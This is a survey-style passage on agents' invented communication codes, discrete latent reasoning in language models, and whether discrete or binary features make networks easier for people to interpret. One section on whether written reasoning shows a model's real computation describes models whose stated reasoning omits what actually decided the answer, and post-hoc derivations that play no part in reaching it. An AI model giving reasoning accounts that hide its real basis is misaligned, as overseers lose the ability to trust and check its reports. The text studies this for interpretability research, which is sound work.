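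In another game, each agent reported one of two numbers in a three-bit message, and half the time the channel flipped one of the bits. A good solution is to send 000 for one number and 111 for the other, since a message with one flipped bit is still closer to the original than to the alternative. The noisy methods found codes of this kind, at least approximately, while the plain straight-through agents sent the same message for both numbers. Vanneste and colleagues think noise helps because it makes the agents try different messages. Their own method, which adds noise before a hard threshold, was the only one that never failed.

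### What the symbols turned out to mean

People can read some of these codes completely. In one riddle, a warden takes a randomly chosen prisoner each day to a room with a light switch, and the prisoners go free if one of them correctly announces that everyone has been there. Foerster and colleagues trained agents on a version with three prisoners. From the third day on, the switch showed whether one or two prisoners had already visited, and a small decision tree could describe the whole strategy. However, a one-bit code that distinguishes only two situations is unlikely to be hard to read.

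The messages about photographs were harder to read. Havrylov and Titov found that symbol 5747 in first position meant that the picture contained an animal, and that messages starting with 5747, 5747, 7125 referred to a particular type of bear. In third position, 5747 matched no obvious category. The agents also used several messages for the same content. Removing the most important symbol from a message reduced the receiver's confidence in the right picture by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.29 for English captions. The invented symbols may therefore be more like letters or syllables than words.

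To make the messages more like English, Havrylov and Titov added a penalty for word sequences that are improbable in English captions. The agents' success rate fell from 95.65% to 52.51%. The penalty affects only the statistics of the messages, so the agents could still use "red" to mean blue.

In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) tested when agents develop a compositional language, in which each symbol stands for one property and new combinations can be understood from their parts. Their game has 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles. One agent sees an object, and the other has to find out two of its properties, such as colour and shape, by asking two one-symbol questions and getting a one-symbol answer to each. All the agents learned to do this perfectly for the training objects,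 but their success on new objects depended on how tightly the channel restricted their communication.

| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Answerer remembers the first round? | Success on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | yes | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | yes | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | no | 74.4% |

With 64 answer symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and used its two answers together as a name for the whole object. The pairs (14, 31) and (40, 1) both meant a red filled triangle. The agents usually failed on new objects because they had no agreed names for them. With 12 answer symbols, there were exactly enough to give each property value its own symbol, but the agents didn't use them that way. The answerer's second symbol couldn't be interpreted without the first.

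Only the tightest channel produced symbols with a stable meaning. One agent used X to ask for the colour, Y for the shape and Z for the style. The answer 1 meant blue after X and triangle after Y, so even here a reader would need to know the question. With four symbols and two rounds, the answerer could give only 16 different pairs of answers, which was just enough for the 16 combinations of two properties but too few to name all 64 objects. The test used only about 13 new objects, but the differences are large. A composed language is one of several ways to earn the full reward, and these agents settled on it only when the alternatives no longer worked.

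*How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) found that agents can communicate using symbols that don't refer to any kind of object. In its game, both agents see two photographs of different things, such as a beaver and a bayonet, and the sender uses one symbol to indicate which is the target. The trained agents succeeded every time on new photographs and 95% of the time on random noise, where guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

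In a harder version, the receiver saw different photographs of the same two things, which should favour symbols for kinds of object. Those agents scored 83% on photographs and 87% on noise. When Bouchacourt and Baroni swapped which of two noise inputs was the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed more than 99% of the time. The symbols therefore seem to describe how the two inputs differ on some low-level property, such as brightness, rather than identify either input.

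Bouchacourt and Baroni measured how similar pairs of photographs were in the internal representations of two communicating agents and in the original input. The two agents' similarities correlated at 0.98 with each other but at only 0.33 with the input. For example, two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input but −0.27 in the sender's representations, where a cabin and a telephone scored 0.94. The agents shared a measure of similarity that does not match how a person would compare the photographs.

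### Can people decode these languages?

In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) translated agents' messages into English using a technique that needs no translated examples. They trained a system on a collection of the messages and a separate collection of English image captions. The translations usually named the main object or theme of a picture but missed details. Their BLEU scores, which measure word overlap with human-written captions, ranged from 6 to 9 out of 100. Messages from untrained agents scored 0.07 and Chinese scored 5.7, so the low scores partly reflect the difficulty of the method.

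For a given set of pictures, the translation quality of one training run's messages did not predict that of another's. Levy and colleagues conclude that each run produces its own language, so a dictionary compiled for one pair of agents may be useless for another.

*The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026) used a classifier to predict an agent's situation from the symbols the agent sent. The classifier was right 58% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 100% for a human-designed code. People might not be able to read the symbols that well, because a classifier can use patterns that no person would notice.

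In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) told existing models that already knew English to invent a concise language for a set of pictures. The invented language worked better than English on some pictures. With descriptions of about ten characters, GPT-4o identified flags 89% of the time, compared with 79% in English. When the receiving model didn't know the sender was using an invented language, its accuracy was 10 to 15 points lower on flags and 30 to 40 points lower on computer-generated scenes of geometric objects. Carmeli and colleagues also report that the models often understood the invented languages better than people did. Starting from a human language therefore doesn't keep messages readable if something rewards brevity.

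Agents that communicate through a discrete channel may still not share a vocabulary. The channel limits how many different messages they can send, but the reward depends only on whether the receiver acts correctly on them. According to *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), most studies don't check whether agents that coordinate successfully interpret their symbols in the same way. Involving people may help. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) cites experiments in which people and language models together developed a vocabulary that was more like human language than what the models produced among themselves.

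### Written reasoning and its replacements

A language model that reasons in writing also sends discrete messages, but to itself. It picks each token from a finite vocabulary, then takes that token as input when computing the next one. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most 16 bits, while a single internal vector in an 8-billion-parameter model, with 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, can hold 65,536 bits.

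Some researchers want to remove this bottleneck because writing out every reasoning step is slow. Coconut feeds the model's last internal vector back in as the next input, without choosing a token. The model can then pass on much more information per step, but people can't read the steps.

*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a middle way, in which the model reasons in a few discrete codes that a decoder can turn back into text.

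1. Turn each written solution into an image of the text, and use an image encoder to compress it into a short series of vectors.
2. Replace each vector with the nearest of 10,000 codes. Train the codes with the straight-through estimator, together with a decoder that rebuilds the written solution from them.
3. Add the codes to the language model's vocabulary, and train the model to produce a series of codes followed by the answer.
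4. Continue with reinforcement learning, which mainly rewards correct answers. A smaller reward depends on whether a second model gets the right answer when it sees the question and the decoded text.

The table compares versions of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on four sets of school-level arithmetic problems. GSM-Hard has the same problems as GSM8K but with larger numbers.

| What the model produces before answering | Average steps | GSM8K | GSM-Hard | SVAMP | MultiArith |
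|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 27.4% | 9.2% | 69.4% | 86.3% |
| Continuous vectors (Coconut) | 6 | 16.9% | 5.4% | 43.6% | 60.3% |
| Continuous vectors (CoLaR) | 32 | 40.0% | 9.2% | 57.7% | 82.2% |
| Discrete codes | 5 | 62.2% | 19.3% | 72.3% | 97.8% |
| Written reasoning | 105 | 83.1% | 52.3% | 82.9% | 98.5% |

The codes did much better than the continuous vectors and used about a twentieth as many steps as written reasoning. But they scored 21 points lower than written reasoning on GSM8K and 33 points lower on GSM-Hard. The real gap may be larger, because the codes were trained with reinforcement learning and the written version was not. Without it, the codes reached only 47.4% on GSM8K. The comparison with continuous reasoning is also uncertain, because Chang and colleagues took the results for competing methods from earlier papers. Coconut did worse than no reasoning at all,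 which may reflect the difficulty of training it more than the limits of continuous vectors.

### Reading the codes back

The evidence that these codes are readable is a few decoded examples. In one, the problem is to find how far James runs in a week if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The decoded text multiplies 3 by 60 to get 180, then 180 by 3 to get 540, which is the correct number, but it gives the unit as miles instead of metres. The decoder isn't given the question, so these numbers must have come from the codes.

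In other examples, Eliza becomes Ethan, and 45 slices of pizza become 45 people at a party. Chang and colleagues treat such errors as harmless because the arithmetic is right. Some loss of detail is unavoidable because the model uses about 6.5 codes per GSM8K problem, which can carry at most 86 bits. The decoder therefore has to fill in much of the text without information from the codes.

A more serious error occurs in a problem about how many years a lemon tree takes to make a profit. The tree costs $90 and produces 2,256,855 lemons a year, which sell for $1.50 each. The decoded text multiplies the 90 by $1.50 to get $135, then multiplies that by 12. These steps don't solve the problem, yet the model correctly answers 1. Either the decoder misread the codes or the model found the answer some other way, and a reader can't tell which from the decoded text.

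The model uses its codes. When Chang and colleagues stopped a vision-language version after four codes, average accuracy fell from 63.2% to 50.8%. This doesn't show that the decoded text describes what the codes do. The reward for useful decoded text doesn't guarantee it either, because the second model also receives the question and can sometimes answer it without the text. A better test would swap one code for another and check whether the decoded text and the answer change in matching ways.

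### Does written reasoning show the real computation?

People can read ordinary written reasoning without a decoder, but it can differ from the computation that produces the answer. The best argument for trusting it comes from the structure of a transformer. At each layer, a position in the text can use only what earlier positions computed in lower layers. The result of the top layer can therefore reach later positions only through the token it selects. If each layer performs one step, any chain of more than 24 dependent steps in a 24-layer model has to pass through the text at some point. The results on GSM-Hard, where accuracy was 9.2% without written steps and 52.3% with them, fit this argument.

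The same structure allows a lot of computation that never appears in the text. Lower layers pass their results directly to later positions as continuous vectors, so the text is a bottleneck only for long chains of computation. Many problems don't need such chains, and the version of Qwen3-4B that wrote nothing still solved 86.3% of the MultiArith problems. On problems this easy, a model could settle on an answer early and then write a plausible derivation that played no part in reaching it.

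Extra tokens can help a transformer even when they are meaningless. In 2024, Jacob Pfau and colleagues trained small transformers to solve two algorithmic tasks after writing a row of dots. The networks could not solve these tasks when they had to answer immediately. The dots give the network more positions at which to compute in parallel, but they don't allow longer chains of steps.

Written reasoning can also leave out what decided the answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern. Text can also carry meanings that a reader does not see.

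Written reasoning is therefore more informative on hard problems, which the model can't solve without it, than on easy ones. Even on a hard problem, the model may not need every sentence it writes. One can check a step by changing it and letting the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on that step in the way the text suggests.

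## Testing whether discrete codes help people understand a network

Changing one step of a written solution can show whether a model depends on that step, but not whether reading the steps, or a list of labelled codes, helps a person predict the network's behavior. Few researchers have tested this with people, and most tests of readability use a language model as the reader.

### What a fair test needs

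To test whether the spam filter is easier to understand with three bits at its bottleneck than with three continuous numbers, we could train both versions and ask people to guess their verdicts on new messages. One group would see the bits and another the numbers, each with written labels, while a third group would see only the messages. We need the third group because people already know what spam looks like and may guess most verdicts without help.

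The two networks should differ in little besides discreteness. They should be equally accurate, because a weaker network may follow cruder rules that are easier to guess. If codebooks raise a language model's loss, it should therefore be compared with a smaller ordinary model that has the same loss. The two networks should also have the same number of active units per input, since ten units take less time to read than a hundred whether or not they are binary. The total number of units to learn should match too.

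The experimenter should draw the units at random, because hand-picked codes show only that some codes are readable. The same people or software should label both sets of units. The test messages should include some that the network gets wrong. Otherwise, a participant can score perfectly by judging the messages and ignoring the codes.

These experiments often use groups that are too small. An experiment needs about 350 independent guesses per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct guesses from 60% to 70% at the usual 5% significance threshold.

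Tests of vector quantization need one more control, because the method divides vectors into groups even when they vary smoothly, and so can create the categories that a reader then finds. *Probing the Latent World* acknowledges that its own symbols could have this problem and suggests looking for clusters in the continuous vectors before quantizing them.

### How a language model scores an explanation

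An add-on network such as a sparse autoencoder can have millions of features, too many for people to label. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to label them automatically for about $200 per million features.

1. Run the model on 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature is active.
2. Show a language model 40 short passages in which the feature fires, with the active tokens marked, and ask it for a brief description.
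3. Give the description and some new passages to a second language model, the scorer, and check how well it can tell where the feature fires.

In detection, the scorer judges whether a passage activates the feature anywhere. In fuzzing, it judges whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. In simulation, an older method, it predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. Detection and fuzzing treat a description as a yes-or-no classifier. Paulo and colleagues justify this by noting that features are off almost everywhere, so most of their variation is between on and off.

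If the passages in step 2 are those with the strongest activations, the description tends to be precise but miss the weaker cases. Passages spread evenly over all activation strengths can produce a description too broad to be useful.

One common summary of the scorer's answers is the F1 measure:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives).

Suppose the feature fires in 50 of 100 passages. If the scorer answers "yes" to 40 of those and to 10 of the others, F1 is 80/(80 + 10 + 10) = 0.80. If it answers "yes" to everything, F1 is still 100/(100 + 50) = 0.67, so a score near 0.67 on such a test is poor.

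An even split also makes descriptions look more exact than they are. In ordinary text, a rare feature might fire in one passage per thousand. At that rate, the scorer with an F1 of 0.80 would produce about 250 false positives for every correct detection.

### Binary and continuous features compared

*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* contains the closest thing to a controlled comparison of discrete and continuous features. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a vector x as

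x̂ = W_dec TopK(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec,

where TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A transcoder has the same form, but it learns to predict a component's output from its input instead of rebuilding the input. Quirke and colleagues made both kinds binary by turning every positive value that survives TopK into a 1. They trained the encoder with a straight-through estimator that uses the slope of a sigmoid.

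Most of their results come from skip-transcoders, which add a continuous term, W_skip x, to the output. This term bypasses the binary features, so they don't form a complete bottleneck.

They trained binary and continuous versions on SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, with the same values of k and three training runs of each. They then sampled 100 features from each of four layers, and Llama 3.1 wrote and scored the descriptions. The two versions had the same sparsity and size, and the features weren't hand-picked. However, the binary versions were less accurate, raising the language model's loss more when they replaced the original component. The test also involved no human readers.

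Binary features matched or beat continuous ones on fuzzing in every layer and at every k when all features counted equally, but continuous features were slightly ahead when features were weighted by how often they fired. Weighting changed the result because of the unreadable binary features that fired on more than half of all tokens. No continuous feature in the layer examined fired on more than 10% of tokens.

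Invented numbers show how the two averages can disagree. Imagine ten features of each kind.

| | Nine rare features | One frequent feature | Plain average F1 | Average weighted by firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | F1 0.90, each on 0.1% of tokens | F1 0.65, on 50% of tokens | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Continuous | F1 0.75, each on 0.1% of tokens | F1 0.70, on 5% of tokens | 0.75 | 0.71 |

In the binary set, the frequent feature accounts for 0.5/0.509, or 98%, of all firing, so the weighted average is almost entirely its score.

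The plain average describes a feature picked at random from the full list, while the weighted average describes one picked from those active on a random token, which is closer to what someone sees when tracing a decision. An experiment by Quirke and colleagues also supports weighting. They sorted features by score into groups that fired equally often, then switched off one group at a time. The effect on the loss was about the same for all but two groups, which had very high scores, so how often a feature fires is a rough guide to how much it matters.

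However, a single frequent feature can dominate the weighted average. If one of 100 sampled features fires on half of all tokens and the other 99 each fire on one in a thousand, that one feature carries 83% of the weight. This may help explain why a single training run on a model with 1.7 billion parameters gave a different result.

| Score on the 1.7-billion model | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
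| Fuzzing, plain average | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Fuzzing, weighted | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, plain average | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Detection, weighted | 0.702 | 0.670 |

Here the binary features score better on every measure, and in detection the continuous features average about what a scorer would get by always answering "yes". One run isn't enough to overturn the results from the smaller model, but it leaves open whether binary features still do worse in larger models.

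### Why some binary features fire constantly

Quirke and colleagues suspect that continuous features store extra information in their weak activations, and that binary coding pushes this information into features that fire all the time. They suggest that polysemanticity may be impossible to remove completely, and advise against binary coding for most purposes.

A narrower explanation also fits these observations. A yes-or-no feature that fires on one token in a thousand conveys about 0.011 bits per token, while one that fires on half of them conveys a full bit. An autoencoder that can no longer use activation strengths can therefore recover information by making features fire more often. The training loss does nothing to discourage this, though a different loss might.

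In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a loss that penalizes features that are active on many inputs in a batch and features that tend to fire together. The resulting binary features fired rarely, without the long tail of constantly active features found in ordinary sparse autoencoders. Binary coding therefore doesn't have to produce such features.

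The average binary feature was no more readable than the average continuous one. In layer 11 of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, 3,882 binary features scored above zero, compared with 2,540 from a TopK autoencoder, but the binary features averaged 0.36 and the TopK features 0.44. The TopK autoencoder had the higher average in all five layers tested across two models. Cho and colleagues reply that their method finds complex features that are hard to put into words, and that it scores best once some low-scoring features are removed, though removing low scorers raises any method's average.

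Their scoring is also lenient. They count how often the scorer accepts a description for tokens on which the feature is prominent, but they never test it on other tokens, so a vague description can score well. They also tried giving each feature several bits, so that it could take more than two strengths. Moving from one bit to three cut the number of active features from 5,464 to 3,023 but raised the average score from 0.36 to 0.39, so stricter discreteness did not make the features clearer on this measure.

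Training problems may also have affected the earlier comparison. When Quirke and colleagues trained their binary autoencoders with the popular optimizer Adam, almost all the features fell out of use. They had to switch optimizers, and some of their networks still had many dead features. The scoring could also be partly responsible, because a passage in which a very frequent feature never fires must be rare and perhaps odd, which makes it a poor negative example.

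Some features may not be binary. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) forced each unit of a network to one of two values and measured how much the loss rose. Some units did not binarize well but were still understandable. One took three values, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. The values of others grew steadily through the text, which directed attention to recent tokens. With binary codes, a reader would have to combine several features to reconstruct such a unit.

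### Can a language model stand in for a human reader?

*C²R* (2026) compared GPT-5-mini's scores with those of people doing the same task. Three people wrote descriptions of 30 features and predicted where those features would fire, making 450 predictions each. The people and GPT-5-mini agreed on 97.3% of predictions, but the correlation between their scores was only 0.74. Scores depend heavily on the hard cases, so a language model can agree with people on nearly every passage and still rank features somewhat differently.

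*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) tested features from a medical search model on five medical experts. Each expert saw a feature's description and a passage and rated, on a four-point scale, whether the feature would activate on the passage. Their averaged ratings were right for 27 of 30 passages, and all three errors were missed activations. But the 30 features came from the 60 with the highest automated scores, so the result doesn't show how well people would do on typical features.

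*From Input to Output* (2026) used a better design, sampling 40 features with low, middling and high scores. Two people who didn't know the scores rated how plausible the descriptions were, and their verdicts matched the automated ones for more than 92% of features. But a plausible description doesn't necessarily help people predict anything.

High automated scores can also be misleading. Quirke and colleagues examined a binary feature with perfect scores, which the language model described as marking "search" and related words, and found that it stayed off at several occurrences of such words. The scoring did not detect this because its negative examples were random passages, which seldom mention searching. Passages about searching in which the feature stays off would have made a harder test.

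The scores may also be unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored the same features after changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured the share of variation in scores that came from lasting differences between features, where a share below 0.5 is poor. When they changed only the wording of the descriptions, the share was about 0.25 for fuzzing in both language models tested, and 0.82 and 0.93 for detection. When they drew a new random sample of passages, the share for detection was also poor, at below 0.2. For every measure except fuzzing, the ten best features under one sample overlapped with the ten best under another about as much as chance would predict.

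Averages over many features were more stable. Mean detection scores in the smaller model stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. Comparing averages, as was done for binary and continuous features, is therefore more reliable than listing the most interpretable features. However, the changes in procedure together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of sparse autoencoder did. The comparison on SmolLM2 reduced this problem by keeping the procedure fixed, but its main measure was fuzzing, which van der Ben and colleagues found unreliable throughout.

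Automated scores are a reasonable first check of whether a description fits the inputs that activate a feature, but they don't measure whether a person can trace the network's decisions or predict its outputs.

### Experiments with people

In *Human-Guided Complexity-Controlled Abstractions*, Peng, Tucker and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can use pictures of a network's codes to choose a network for a new task. They trained networks with codebooks to recognize ten kinds of clothing, then gradually increased a penalty on the entropy of the code choice, saving versions of the networks along the way. The penalty made the networks use fewer and broader codes, so that shirts, pullovers and coats might share one.

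Eighty people, in four groups of 20, each chose between four saved versions of a network. In the main question, they had to pick the version best suited to sorting clothes into tops, shoes and everything else. One group saw pictures the network had generated from its codes, and another saw a graph of its reconstruction error. The other two groups saw the same kinds of display for an older type of codebook network.

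| Display | Chose the best version |
|---|---|
| New method, pictures of codes | 55% |
| New method, error graph | 10% |
| Older method, pictures of codes | 10% |
| Older method, error graph | 10% |

Guessing would give 25%. The difference between 11 people out of 20 and 2 out of 20 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the experiment doesn't show that discreteness helped. No group saw a continuous network, although Peng and colleagues included one in their computer experiments. An error graph doesn't show which clothes a network groups together, so almost any informative picture might have helped people more.

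The comparison with the older method is more revealing, because that method's codes were also discrete but its pictures didn't help. Its penalty made the codes blurrier instead of reducing their number. The instructions told participants to prefer the version with the fewest pictures that could still separate the categories. Participants succeeded at applying this rule, which is easier than working out for themselves how a network behaves.

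Binary rationales, the words a classifier is allowed to see, give people a more direct task. In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a model to select between 10% and 50% of the words in a film review. They showed only these words to 110 online workers, who guessed whether the review was positive or negative. For comparison, workers also saw randomly chosen words of the same total length. No worker saw the same review twice. The table gives the workers' F1 on negative reviews.

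| Share of words shown | Words chosen by the model | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 |

When readers saw 10% of the text, their overall accuracy was 61% with the model's words and 63% with random ones, so the shortest selections gave them no advantage. The benefit of longer selections levelled off at around 40% of the text. This counts against the common assumption that the smallest explanation is the easiest to understand. A short selection can leave out a word that reverses a phrase's meaning, such as "not" before "life-affirming".

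Shen and colleagues used only reviews that the model had classified correctly, so a worker who understood the review would predict the model's output even without understanding the model. The study also lacked a continuous control, in which workers would have seen graded highlighting.

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studied how many concepts people can handle. Its 125 online participants looked at photographs of scenes, marked which of 8, 16 or 32 named concepts were present, and picked which of four scene types they thought the network had chosen. The explanation gave each concept a positive or negative weight for each scene type. Another group saw ten example images per scene type instead of concepts.

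| Explanation | Concepts recognized | Median time per image | Network's choice predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column gives the accuracy of choosing the scene type with the highest total weight, based on the concepts each participant marked. More concepts took longer to check and did not improve prediction. If the four groups were about equal in size, the 4.8-point lead over example images is smaller than its margin of error. When participants could choose between explanations with 4 to 64 concepts, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32, and 6% preferred 64. By comparison, the language model with codebooks on its attention heads activates 3,072 codes for every token.

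In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied how people follow written rules, without using a neural network. They recruited 900 people for six experiments and kept the 367 who passed practice questions and didn't take unusually long breaks. The rules concerned the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants worked out what the rules recommended, checked a recommendation, or judged whether changing one fact would alter the verdict.

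Each extra line of rules added about one second to the response time, and each new concept (a combination of conditions used in several rules) added about six. People were 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rules repeated the conditions. Neither change had a clear effect on accuracy, perhaps because participants were asked to put accuracy before speed.

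A labelled code, much like a named concept, shortens the rule but requires the reader to look up or remember its meaning. Replacing part of a network with codes might therefore slow a reader down at first. Lage and colleagues gave each person at most 18 questions, each about a new alien, so the results don't show whether named concepts help once a reader has learned them.

These studies measured different senses of interpretability.

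| Study | Reader | Task | Sense of "interpretable" | Discrete and continuous versions compared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quirke and colleagues | language model | tell where a feature fires | a unit can be described | yes |
| Cho and colleagues | language model | accept or reject a description | a unit can be described | yes |
| *Explanations that Transfer* | 5 medical experts | tell where a feature fires | a unit can be described | no |
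| Peng and colleagues | 80 people | choose a network for a task | close to prediction | no |
| Shen and colleagues | 110 people | guess the verdict | prediction | no |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | 125 people | recognize concepts, guess the verdict | description and prediction | no |
| Lage and colleagues | 367 people | follow rules by hand | a decision can be traced | no |

### Discreteness, sparsity, size and names

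A discrete bottleneck usually has few codes active at a time, a limited list of possible codes, and written labels for those codes. Any of these features could make the bottleneck easier to understand, so a good result from testing them together doesn't show that discreteness is responsible.

Sparsity has some effect on interpretability even without discreteness. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4o's average rating of continuous TopK features fell from above 4.0 to about 3.7 as the number of active features rose from 48 to 72. But activating more features doesn't always reduce interpretability. When Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) doubled the number of active features from 32 to 64 in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, fuzzing accuracy fell from 74.6% to 71.8% for sparse autoencoders but rose slightly, from 86.4%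 to 86.9%, for skip-transcoders. Switching from sparse autoencoders to skip-transcoders, without any change in discreteness, thus affected accuracy more than doubling the active features did.

Sparsity and discreteness can conflict. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* found that networks with fewer non-zero weights had smaller, more readable circuits, but that their units were generally harder to reduce to two values.

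A network may be easier to understand when it uses fewer units or has fewer available. People in the clothing experiment did well when a network had merged its codes into a few broad ones. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compared features of image models with concepts that people had labelled. It used pairs of synthetic images that differed in exactly one attribute, and checked whether the matching feature responded to the change. Moderate numbers of features gave the best match, and larger dictionaries could do worse. These features were continuous, so having fewer units may help whether or not they are discrete.

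A neuron's name can mislead people because it can depend on the images used to label the neuron. Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled 123 neurons of one network twice, using a different collection of annotated images each time, and 60 neurons received very different labels. One was labelled "pool table" with one collection and "horse" with the other. A test of codes should therefore use the same labelling data for the discrete and continuous versions. Names chosen before training avoid this problem, but the codes may then carry extra information through leakage.

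Isolating the effect of discreteness requires changing it while everything else stays the same. *Harnessing Discrete Representations For Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows why this matters, although it measured networks' accuracy and not human understanding. It trained networks to predict how an environment would change, giving them the same discrete information either as codebook vectors or as a long string of zeros with a 1 marking each chosen code. The zeros and ones worked far better, so the benefit came from the sparse binary format and not from discreteness itself. People might also respond differently to the same code depending on whether they see a number, a picture or a label.

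A similar control is possible for binary and continuous features. Quirke and colleagues describe a continuous feature that was strongly active mainly in the documentation of Python code but weakly active in all sorts of text. A researcher could rescore such features, counting them as "on" only above a certain strength. If continuous features then scored as well as binary ones, the binary advantage would come from ignoring weak activations, which a reader can do without retraining anything. However, the network may still use the weak activations that the reader ignores, whereas binary features inside a true bottleneck would prevent it from doing so.
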